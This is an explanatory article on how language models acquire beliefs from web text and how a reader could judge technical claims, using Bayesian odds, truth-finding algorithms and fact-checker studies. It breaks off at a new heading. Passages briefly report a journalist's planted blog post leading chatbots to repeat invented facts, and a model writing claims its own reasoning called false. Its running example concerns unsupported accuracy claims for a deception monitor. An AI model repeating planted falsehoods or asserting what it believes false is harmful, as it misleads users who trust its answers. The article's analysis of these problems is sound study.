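# Teaching language models to weigh the credibility of technical claims found on the web

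## What is a credible technical claim, and where do language models get their beliefs?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text what tends to come next, and uses this to produce new text. Much of what it learns from comes from the web, which holds careful measurements and proofs but also advertising, guesswork and copies of both, often written with the same confidence. A person who doubts a page can find out who wrote it, look for the evidence and see what other people have found. People who rely on a language model usually see its answers without the cues that surrounded the original page, so it matters to them how far the model makes similar checks, either while it learns or later when it searches.

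A technical claim is a statement about how something works or performs that one could support with evidence such as a measurement, an experiment or a proof. For example, "This battery keeps 80% of its capacity after a thousand charges" is a technical claim, but "This battery is a joy to own" is not. A statement can be a technical claim even if it is false or nobody has gathered the evidence yet.

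### Tone, standing, support and truth

In an invented example, a company writes on its blog that its monitor, a program that reads a language model's outputs and flags the deceptive ones, catches 99% of deceptive outputs. The post gives no test data, and twenty other sites copy the claim. Real posts much like this one are easy to find.

The claim sounds confident because it gives a round figure without hedging. That confidence is weak evidence that the claim is true, since a company could write the same sentence whether it had run a thorough trial or none.

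The company's source credibility is harder to judge. Source credibility here means how far a source should be trusted, given who it is and how often it has been right. Research on persuasion, which goes back to Carl Hovland's group at Yale, uses the same term for how believable an audience finds a speaker, even if the audience is wrong. Hovland's group also usefully distinguished expertise from trustworthiness. The monitor's makers probably know their product better than anyone else does, but they also profit from a high number.

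Support is the evidence the company offers, and here it offers none. A reader would want to know which outputs the company tested, who decided that an output was deceptive, and how many honest outputs the monitor flagged. Truth is separate from support. The monitor may really catch 99% of deceptive outputs of some kind, but an outsider can't tell from the post. The twenty copies make the claim look widely accepted, but they add no support if none of the copyists tested anything.

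A claim can have some of these properties and lack others, as a real case shows. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2025, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and the model behind it could effectively classify only academic writing. An accuracy figure can hold for one sort of text and be badly wrong for another, so good support includes a description of the test material.

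The legal wording is instructive. As the Federal Register (2025) records, the FTC alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it when it made it. Falsity concerns truth; the lack of substantiation concerns support. The FTC's final order accordingly forbids Workado to advertise how well its detection products work unless it holds "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and obliges it to keep that evidence. Under such a rule a company that guesses a number and turns out to be right has still made a claim it was not entitled to make. (The case ended in a settlement, so the figures remain the FTC's allegations.)

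A technical claim is credible if its support and its source together make it reasonable to believe. Even so, a credible claim can be false, just as an unsupported one can be true. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer to how much a confident report from a given source should change a reader's belief.

### How a model acquires its beliefs

The process begins with collecting text. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, outlines the text used for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It includes Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages, as well as pages gathered by Anthropic's own crawler, datasets from other companies, text written by other models, and material from physical texts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, which has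 two configurations called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, adds that the company cleans and filters its data using methods that include removing duplicates and classifying documents.

Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The model predicts each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. After the words "our monitor catches" in the invented post, for example, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This adjustment reduces a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. If that token is "99", the penalty with natural logarithms is about 4.6 when the model gave it a probability of 0.01 and about 0.7 when the model gave it 0.5.

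This formula has no term for truth, so the penalty is the same whether or not the monitor works. Pretraining doesn't require anyone to label sentences true or false. A model can still benefit from learning that some kinds of text agree with the rest of the corpus more often than others, and experiments can measure how much of this it learns.

What a language model learns depends a good deal on how often facts are repeated in its training data. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), engineers at the Russian company Yandex report that after they added useful factual pages to a much larger corpus, long training runs did not bring the expected gains on factual questions. They attribute this to each useful fact having become a smaller share of the corpus. Varied wording also helped. On a test drawn from Wikipedia, a model trained on repeated copies of encyclopedia pages scored 59.5%, and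 adding rewritten versions of the pages and questions about them raised the score by 6.9 percentage points.

Removing duplicates should catch those of the twenty copies that repeat the post word for word. Reworded copies are more likely to survive, and the rewording resembles what the Yandex engineers do on purpose to make a model retain a fact. Yandex tested encyclopedia facts, not marketing claims, so the comparison is an inference, but the training procedure would not treat the two differently by default.

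A model can forget facts it learned earlier in training. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, includes an experiment in which a model learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining. The model learned the highest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 training steps.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of text. Anthropic says the purpose is to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's stated values. Fine-tuning can also add facts, but it seems poorly suited to that. Gekhman and colleagues, whose work the Yandex engineers cite, found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, and that intensive training on new facts can make them invent facts more often. Fine-tuning probably has more effect on how a model talks about what it learned earlier, including how sure it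 sounds.

The last route is the model's context, the text it reads as it writes its answer, which can shape the answer without changing the model's weights. When a model searches the web, software places the pages it finds in that context. In Yandex's tests, a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger model without it on short factual questions. This route is also open to anyone who can publish a web page. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, records that a BBC journalist put invented facts in a blog post and that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini soon repeated them as true.

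### Where credibility can enter

Developers can first discount a weak claim when they choose the training text. They could drop the monitor post, or keep only one copy of it. But the amount of text makes careful checking difficult. Yandex trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters (weights) to pick out pages with useful facts, and estimated that running it over the whole corpus would take more than 200,000 hours of graphics processor time. The engineers therefore discarded most pages with filters that needed less computation, and ran the large classifier on only about 5% of the corpus. Tracing each claim to its evidence would take far more work than scoring each page once.

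Selection also loses good material. The Yandex engineers searched for pages that helped answer their test questions, confirmed that training on those pages raised scores, and then looked for the pages in their own corpus. Of the top five pages per question, 35% had survived selection, filters had removed 24%, and 41% had never entered the raw collection. A developer who filters more strictly against unsupported claims should expect to lose some supported ones too.

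Credibility can also affect what a model learns during training. The model might learn more from a page that shows signs of reliability, or store the monitor figure as a vendor's claim rather than a fact about the monitor. Pretraining has an advantage over any page-by-page filter because it covers the whole corpus. In principle, the model can learn that vendors' accuracy figures tend to disagree with later independent tests.

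The remaining opportunity comes when the model reads pages to answer a question. By then the claim at issue is known, and the model can look for a test report, trace the twenty copies to their common origin, or search for anyone who has tried the product. Mistakes also do less damage at this stage, because a bad page in the context affects one conversation, while a bad belief in the weights affects every conversation until someone retrains the model. But more reading does not always help. When the Yandex engineers put irrelevant documents in front of their model, its scores fell by 30–40% compared with no documents, and special training cut the loss to 10%. A page that is on topic, confidently worded and unsupported is presumably harder to set aside than an irrelevant one.

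### What "the model believes" means

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. Here, "believes" means only that the model treats a claim as true when it answers, reasons and acts, which implies nothing about consciousness.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed a definition of this kind in *The MASK Benchmark* to test whether models lie, since a lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes. In their example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also direct a traveller to Paris if they want to reach the capital. They asked a model each question three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having no belief. By that standard, a model that endorses the monitor's 99% in one conversation and doubts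 it in the next has no belief about the claim.

Is "belief" more than a convenient word, then? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat this as something to measure. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who the hidden werewolf is in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they requested 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then supposed that one number *z*, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief, and that every output depended on *z* alone. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, the formula is

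logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β are constants for each type of question. If a model's answers had no common source, no single number could predict them. For the most capable models, a *z* inferred from some of the answers put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would manage half. Weaker models did much less well. The study covers only yes-or-no unknowns, and a model can be perfectly consistent about something it has no good reason to believe.

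Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case shifts as it reasons, so it can hold a belief in one conversation that it does not hold in general. This may happen to a model that has just read the monitor post.

Ordinary speech distinguishes repeating a claim from believing it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd as an assertion, because asserting something means vouching for it. It no longer sounds odd if the speaker is reading the first half off a worksheet. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on such sentences. When the speaker in the story was reading aloud, the share of the models' answers that accepted the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without it. For an ordinary sentence, the share rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The models' written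 reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about a famous paradox, so the result is weak evidence about how they treat their own statements.

Better evidence comes from what models write under instruction. Anthropic reports that, when steered by a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning text described the claims as false and the request as low in harm. A claim can even guide a model's work for a while without becoming a firm belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models often abandoned claims planted by a prompt once someone challenged them.

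Including the 99% figure in a summary of the monitor post doesn't show that the model believes it. A better test is to ask the model how many people a firm that has bought the monitor should keep on to check outputs by hand. If the model recommends cutting the team because the monitor will miss so little, it is relying on the claim, even if its answer never mentions the figure.

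## How much should a confident claim change what a reader believes?

A firm that cuts its checking staff on the strength of the monitor's 99% figure has acted on a belief. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the strength that belief should have after a new report. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

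posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The prior odds express the reader's belief before reading the report, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the report is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a buyer gives the monitor claim a probability of 0.2 before reading the post, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that a company whose monitor caught 99% of deceptive outputs would publish such a post with probability 0.9, and a company whose monitor caught fewer would publish it with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the buyer's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.27.

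These numbers are invented, and they can't be derived from Bayes' rule. The 0.6, the share of companies with a weak monitor that would make the claim anyway, probably matters most here, and it is the number a reader is least likely to think about. If it were 0.3, the same post would raise belief to 0.43, but if it were 0.9, belief would stay at 0.2.

Confident wording supports a claim only if true claims are worded confidently more often than false ones are. If the two rates are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader should ignore the tone. The ratio can also fall below 1. People who have measured something carefully often mention margins of error and awkward cases. In a field where they usually do, a round number stated without qualification should slightly lower a reader's belief in the claim.

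### Copies and replications

A buyer who counts the twenty copies of the post as twenty independent reports will multiply the prior odds by 1.5 twenty times. That gives odds of about 830 and a belief of 0.999, although nobody has tested the monitor. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved that this is a mistake. When a source X makes a claim and a source Y agrees, their joint likelihood ratio is

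[P(X if true) / P(X if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) / P(Y given X, if false)]

The second fraction measures what Y adds. A site that reprints 40% of the company's posts without checking them is as likely to reprint a false one as a true one, so the fraction is 0.4/0.4, or 1, and the site adds nothing. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector, meaning that whether a claim is true makes no difference to whether the source repeats it, even if the source doesn't repeat everything.

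A more critical site might reprint this claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Seeing the claim there multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.25, which raises the buyer's belief from 0.27 to 0.32. Twenty such sites would multiply the odds by 1.25 twenty times only if each could catch errors that the others miss.

Readers often don't know whether sources are independent. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence of a connection, a reader may assume the sources are independent and count how many agree. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field often take their views from the same third party. Copying is easy on the web, so Goldman's position seems the safer default there.

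Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that this matters for how people should treat rumours. A site could check nothing itself but reprint claims only from companies whose earlier figures held up. If it reprinted the monitor post, that would be some evidence about the company, and so about the claim. Goldman's formula can account for this site, because the site is more likely to reprint a true claim than a false one. A reader should therefore find out how a site chooses what to copy before giving its copy no weight.

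A replication is much stronger evidence than a company post. Suppose a laboratory with no ties to the company tests the monitor on its own material, and would confirm the 99% figure with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 16, so a confirmation raises the buyer's belief from 0.27 to 0.86, about as much as seven independent company posts would. If the laboratory fails to confirm the figure, the buyer's belief drops to 0.07. This calculation assumes that the laboratory's errors are unrelated to the company's, which would not hold if the laboratory borrowed the company's test set.

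### When the source's reliability is unknown

So far the buyer has known how likely the company is to boast, but a reader usually has to judge the source and the claim at the same time, and an implausible claim is a reason to doubt whoever makes it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of a reader who sees an acquaintance assert online that vaccination causes autism. Her trust in the acquaintance should fall, but her belief in the claim may rise a little if she had thought the acquaintance reliable.

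Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simple model of this. With probability *r* the source is fully reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is. When the source reports directly on the claim, the likelihood ratio is

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

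Setting *r* to 0.3 and *a* to 6/7 exactly reproduces the monitor example's report probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. In the model, the post lowers the buyer's probability that the company is reliable from 0.3 to 0.09, even as it raises the buyer's belief in the claim from 0.2 to 0.27. If the laboratory then confirms the claim, trust in the company recovers to 0.29. Madsen reports an experiment in which participants' trust followed this U-shaped path, falling after a surprising report and recovering as more reports agreed.

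The advice to seek independent sources also doesn't always hold in this model. Bovens and Hartmann find that a second positive report from the same instrument gives more support than one from a new instrument whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half. In one of their examples, two reports from a single instrument bring belief to 0.80, compared with 0.77 for one report from each of two instruments. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works.

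This doesn't help the monitor company, because an unreliable company in the example makes the claim six times out of seven. A second test by the same company would raise the buyer's belief only from 0.27 to 0.28, while a similar report from an independent company would raise it to 0.36. Reposting the old figure without a new test would leave it at 0.27.

Bovens and Hartmann show that a second report of success from the same source can lower a reader's belief in a hypothesis. This can happen when the source is probably unreliable and would report success whatever it found, and when the reported results would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were true. The second report then strengthens the suspicion that the source always reports success.

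Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats unreliable sources as systematically biased rather than random, and recovers the ordinary view that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than uniform evidence does. His assumption seems more realistic for commercial claims, since a vendor with something to sell errs in a predictable direction.

Erik Olsson's rival model, which Merdes and colleagues compare with the first, lets reliability range from perfect accuracy through randomness to consistent lying. This allows for deceivers, but a reader who starts out sure that a claim is false may come to see a source that keeps asserting it as a liar, and then count each further assertion as evidence against the claim. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem of learning whom to trust when one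 has only testimony.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Someone with access to millions of pages is better placed to judge a claim, because many pages answer the same questions. Their answers also disagree more than one might expect. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) covers websites that list stock prices and flight times, where the researchers had expected fairly clean data. They found a large amount of inconsistency, and some sources with quite low accuracy.

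At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, set out to rate pages by the correctness of their facts. Software extracted simple facts, such as a person's nationality, and the team defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives is correct. This looks circular, since a source is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sources give it. The way out is to start with a guess and improve it:

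1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, use those accuracies to work out how probable each answer is.
3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Their example for step 2 has six pages on Barack Obama's nationality. Four give the United States and two give Kenya. Suppose each page is right with probability 0.6 and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. A page then gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.04, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.04, or 15. The United States scores 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 50,625, Kenya scores 15 × 15 = 225, and the nine answers that no page gives score 1 each. The probability that the United States is correct is therefore 50,625/50,859, or 0.995. Mediocre sources can produce near-certainty because there are many possible wrong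 answers, and sources that err independently seldom give the same one.

In step 3, a page that had answered only this question would get an accuracy of 0.995 or 0.004, and a page with more facts would get an average. The full method also estimates whether the software extracted each page's facts correctly, because extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

Dong and colleagues ran the method on 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages for accuracy. The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. They also checked by hand 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5.

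The inspection also found that 12 of the 100 sites had earned their scores largely with trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. A company could likewise be right about its address and product names but wrong about its monitor. Another weakness is that the method needs several sources that have each found out the answer, and the company is the only source for the 99% figure.

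Mukherjee (2017), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Credibility Analysis in Evolving Online Communities*, adds writing style to the joint estimate of users' trustworthiness and their statements' credibility. One example is a health forum post that blames a drug for peeling skin, in language so lurid that the report seems doubtful. The data determine how much weight tone gets in the estimate.

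### How copying defeats the method

Multiplying by 15 for each page assumes that the pages err independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example where sources share errors. Five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all of them, while the fourth and fifth copy from the third and add mistakes of their own. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Weighting the sources by estimated accuracy makes the results worse. The copied answers win the first vote, so the third and fourth sources look the most accurate, and their errors count for more in the next round.

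The remedy is to look for shared mistakes, because two careful sources will often agree by both being right but will rarely make the same error independently. With an error rate of 0.2, a hundred possible wrong answers, and a copier that copies 80% of its entries, the study's formulas imply that one shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, compared with about 400 for one shared false answer. The procedure has to estimate copying, accuracy and truth together, since nobody knows at the start which answers are false. On the five sources, it eventually gets every researcher right.

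It also worked on real data. The researchers took author lists from 877 online bookshops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Share of author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Allowing for copying, ignoring accuracy | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar answers | 89% |

Weighting bookshops by accuracy helped even without a check for copying. In simulations where most sources were copiers, the same method did worse than a majority vote. The ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most were not especially good, and a vote among those ten scored 58%.

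Deliberate deception is harder to stop. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, a thousand falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not establish a single false value. But four falsifiers could establish one if they were right about everything else and supplied a fifth of their entries independently. Establishing five false values took more than 700 falsifiers of the same kind. A source can therefore build a good record on easy facts and use it to get one lie accepted, which is discouraging for anyone judging an isolated technical claim.

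In 2015 the Google team still regarded detecting copies across billions of sources as unfinished work. The monitor post would be a hard case for this approach because the copies share one figure that nobody has shown to be false. They would be easier to detect if they also repeated a mistake, such as a wrong launch date.

### Can a novice still judge the source?

Most readers have no database of sources and can't assess the technical evidence themselves. If an outside researcher disputes the company's 99%, can the buyer have good reason to trust one expert over the other? Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman thinks a novice can do better, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases,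 and track records.

The arguments on each side help a novice less than one would hope, because they rest mostly on statements the novice can't check, which Goldman calls esoteric. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, the novice can still infer that the first side probably knows more. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, because people can be coached to give them without knowing anything about the subject.

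Agreement among credentialed experts is weaker evidence when their judgments aren't independent. An entire field may share a bias, or may habitually exaggerate its results to outsiders because it depends on them for funding. A small group of independent experts can therefore deserve more weight than a large group that follows a few leaders.

Interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the drugs were equally good in both groups and that the nonprofit studies were right. Then at least 33 of the 38 bad drugs in every hundred would have escaped an unfavourable report from a company study. The likelihood ratio of such a report could not exceed about 1.15, so it should hardly move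 a reader at all. (Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, in which case the reports deserve more credit.)

Goldman puts most hope in track records. He argues that novices can check some of them without being experts, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts could assess when it was made. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse far in the future, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Experts who pass such tests can then vouch for others and train them, which helps novices assess more experts.

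A critic can reply that using these cues well takes some expertise, for instance to know which past successes are relevant to the present dispute. Goldman concedes part of this, since jurors can't collect the witnesses' records themselves, and his own verdict is "decidedly mixed". The objection is strongest where outcomes stay hidden. A car owner soon learns that a repair has failed, but a deceptive output that the monitor misses looks honest to the buyer, so years of use may reveal little about how many it misses. To measure that, someone has to test the monitor on outputs already known to be deceptive and publish how many it flags. A novice can understand that count, but judging whether the test outputs resemble the ones the monitor will process in use takes more knowledge.

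## How do fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source?

Professional fact-checkers are novices on most of the subjects they check, and they can lose their jobs over a mistake. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University evaluate websites. Participants thought aloud as they worked on live sites, and they could go anywhere on the web. Wineburg told Stanford News, in *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, that he and McGrew had assumed all three groups would be good at evaluating websites.

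### Two organisations of paediatricians

In the first task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying. One was on the site of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other was on that of the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools against programmes that single out any group of pupils, although studies find that LGBT pupils suffer more bullying than others. Readers would not learn the group's history from a quick look at the page, which had an official-looking logo, the motto "Best for Children", an abstract and a list of references.

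All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians wouldn't commit themselves, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College.

One fact-checker, whom Wineburg and McGrew call Checker C, spent eight seconds on the College's page and then searched for its name. Wikipedia's entry described the split and linked to newspaper and civil liberties reports about the group. He returned to the article after 80 seconds and stopped at a phrase about not singling out any group, which he now took to refer to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

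One historian, who never left the page, thought it was "pretty reliable" because a doctor had written it and it cited experts. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references. Most of these led to refereed journals, but two led to Yahoo News blogs and one to an online dictionary. Even a journal article supports a claim only if its findings bear on that claim, and a reader can't tell whether they do from a list of titles.

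### The other two tasks

The second task used an article on minimumwage.com which used Denmark as an example to argue that higher wages would raise American food prices and cost jobs. The site named its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a nonprofit sponsoring nonpartisan research. Neither that site nor the institute's disclosed that both were products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to Berman, as did six historians and ten students. Most of the students and historians first needed a hint that somebody else was paying for the site.

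In the third task, participants tried to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine pupils who sued California over teachers' job security. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Students found his name fastest, but they often took it from a partisan site without confirming it.

| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying: score on the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
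| Bullying: time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum wage: score before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Lawsuit: score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: time to name the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

(The times for leaving the College's page omit the two historians and nine students who never left it.)

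The groups were small, but the differences between them were large, so the sample size probably matters less than what the scores measure. On the minimum wage task, participants could get full marks for identifying the public relations firm, without working out whether higher wages had raised food prices in Denmark. The study is good evidence that fact-checkers quickly find out who is behind a page, but it provides little evidence of how well they judge the page's factual claims.

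### Lateral reading as a procedure

Wineburg and McGrew attribute the fact-checkers' success to lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page early to find out what other sources say about it and its claim. The opposite is vertical reading, in which the reader stays on the page and studies its prose, design and references. From the recordings one can put the procedure together roughly like this:

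1. Look at the page just long enough to see who publishes it and what it claims.
2. Search for the publisher in a new tab, with its name in quotation marks and extra words such as "funding".
3. Read through the search results before opening any of them.
4. Open a few results from publishers with no stake in the matter, and follow their citations to the original reporting.
5. Return to the first page, if it still seems worth reading.

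The wording of the search matters. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed the name as two words without quotation marks. She got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and soon gave up and went back to the article.

Wineburg and McGrew call the third step click restraint. In the lawsuit task, Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds on the results page, reading the web addresses and the short extracts under each link. She skipped the first three results, all from Welch's own organisation, as well as the sites of a teachers' union and a group she didn't recognise. She then opened three news stories and the Wikipedia entry. A high ranking is a poor reason to trust a page, since publishers can use keywords and other techniques to move their pages up the results.

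Checker A's work on the minimum wage site shows the fourth step. She skipped four results and opened SourceWatch, which described the institute as one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created. She followed its citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name. The story confirmed that a New York Times reporter had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had its own office. All this took her a little over two minutes.

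Lateral reading still requires the checker to trust somebody. Checker D had to know which news organisations were reliable, and Checker A had to know that nonprofit status proves very little. The method replaces a judgement about one unknown source with judgements about several better-known ones, which is usually an improvement. It also helps that a publisher has much less control over what other people write about it than over its own page.

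### Cues that a publisher can fake

Readers who stay on the page rely on credibility heuristics, quick rules for judging a page such as trusting a familiar name or a professional look. In *How Do Users Evaluate the Credibility of Web Sites?*, Fogg and colleagues (2003) asked more than 2,500 people to compare pairs of live sites and comment on their credibility. The site's appearance came up most often, in about 46% of comments, while about 14% mentioned whether the information was accurate. People may not know what persuades them, so these figures show what they noticed and thought worth mentioning.

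In *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010) held focus groups and found that people judged credibility by more than appearance. People trusted names they recognised, which a publisher can exploit by choosing a name much like a respected one. They trusted what other people recommended, but a company can buy reviews and links. They trusted claims that several sites agreed on, and the twenty copies of the monitor post would pass that test. They distrusted sites that broke their expectations, for instance with spelling mistakes, which a dishonest publisher can avoid with a decent template and a proofreader. They also distrusted pages that seemed to be selling something, a suspicion that Berman and Company's client industries avoided by speaking through an institute with a neutral name.

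None of these rules is foolish. Reliable organisations often do have well-made sites and good reputations. But a cue that is cheap to copy tends towards a likelihood ratio of 1. A web address ending in .org is an extreme case, because anyone can register one. Even so, when Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, asked 87 American students to evaluate a site that rejects mainstream climate science, 23 treated the .org address as a sign of reliability. Another 21 answers gave credit for the mere presence of links, 14 judged the site by its appearance, and 14 relied on what its own "About" page said. (An answer could use several cues.)

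Wineburg and McGrew count lateral reading as a heuristic too, because it is quick and ignores most of the available text. They consider it a strong heuristic and relying on the web address a weak one.

### Can people learn it?

Breakstone and colleagues added four one-hour modules on judging sources to the online nutrition course that the 87 students were taking. The average score on a 13-point test rose from 3.95 before the modules to 7.08 afterwards, and the number of students who looked beyond the climate site rose from 3 to 67. The lessons used examples from nutrition and the test covered social and political subjects, so the students could apply what they had learned to other subjects.

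But the study had no control group, and the two versions of the test may not have been equally hard. Students gained 4.1 points when they took them in one order and 2.2 in the other. More worryingly, only 36 of the 67 lateral readers correctly questioned the climate site. The other 31 also looked elsewhere, but then either accepted the site or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

*Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared students who were taught lateral reading with students who were not. Four instructors each taught a civics course both with and without the lessons. In total, 136 students received the lessons and 94 did not. The lessons took six class sessions, with three homework assignments. Students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find its original version, investigate its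 source, and start the search again if they got stuck.

Each student then judged four pieces of online content. The table gives the share who both read laterally and reached the right conclusion.

| Type of problem | With lessons | Without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science and medical claims | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Claims from campaign groups and industry | 14.2% | 1.2% |

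Before the lessons, no share in either group was above about 3%. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between instructors and students, the lessons multiplied the odds of reaching any given score by 5.66 (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7) for a student who did none of the homework. Each assignment a student attempted multiplied the odds by a further 1.62, so the total was roughly 15 for a student who attempted two, which was about average. Some of the increase linked to homework is presumably due to keener students doing more of it.

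These are large relative gains from a very low start, but the average student who had the lessons still handled only about one problem in four correctly. Both studies tested students within weeks of the lessons, in a course that had told them to check things, and neither shows that students kept the habit.

### When searching makes things worse

Searching can also strengthen a false belief. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*) describes five experiments in which people judged news articles, most of them recent. In the first, encouraging people to search made them 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. About 18% of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading changed their answer to true, while only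 about 6% of those who had believed it changed their minds the other way.

The researchers recorded what some participants typed and which results they saw. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. The search terms strongly affected the results, because a distinctive headline mostly matches pages that repeat the story. When someone searched for the false article's own headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% for other searches.

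These participants do not seem to have been reading laterally. Nobody had taught them to investigate the publisher, read the results before clicking, or avoid search terms supplied by the story itself. The historian who found only minimumwage.com's own pages made much the same mistake. But the 31 students who read laterally and still misjudged the climate site had been taught to do so, so instruction reduces the problem without removing it.

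Recent stories are harder to check. Students in Brodsky and colleagues' study succeeded most often on fake news, and one solved such a problem by finding an article on Snopes, a fact-checking site that had already investigated the story. There may be no such article yet for a day-old story. A reader who finds only repetitions of the story should believe it about as much as before, which people evidently find difficult.

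### From advocacy sites to technical claims

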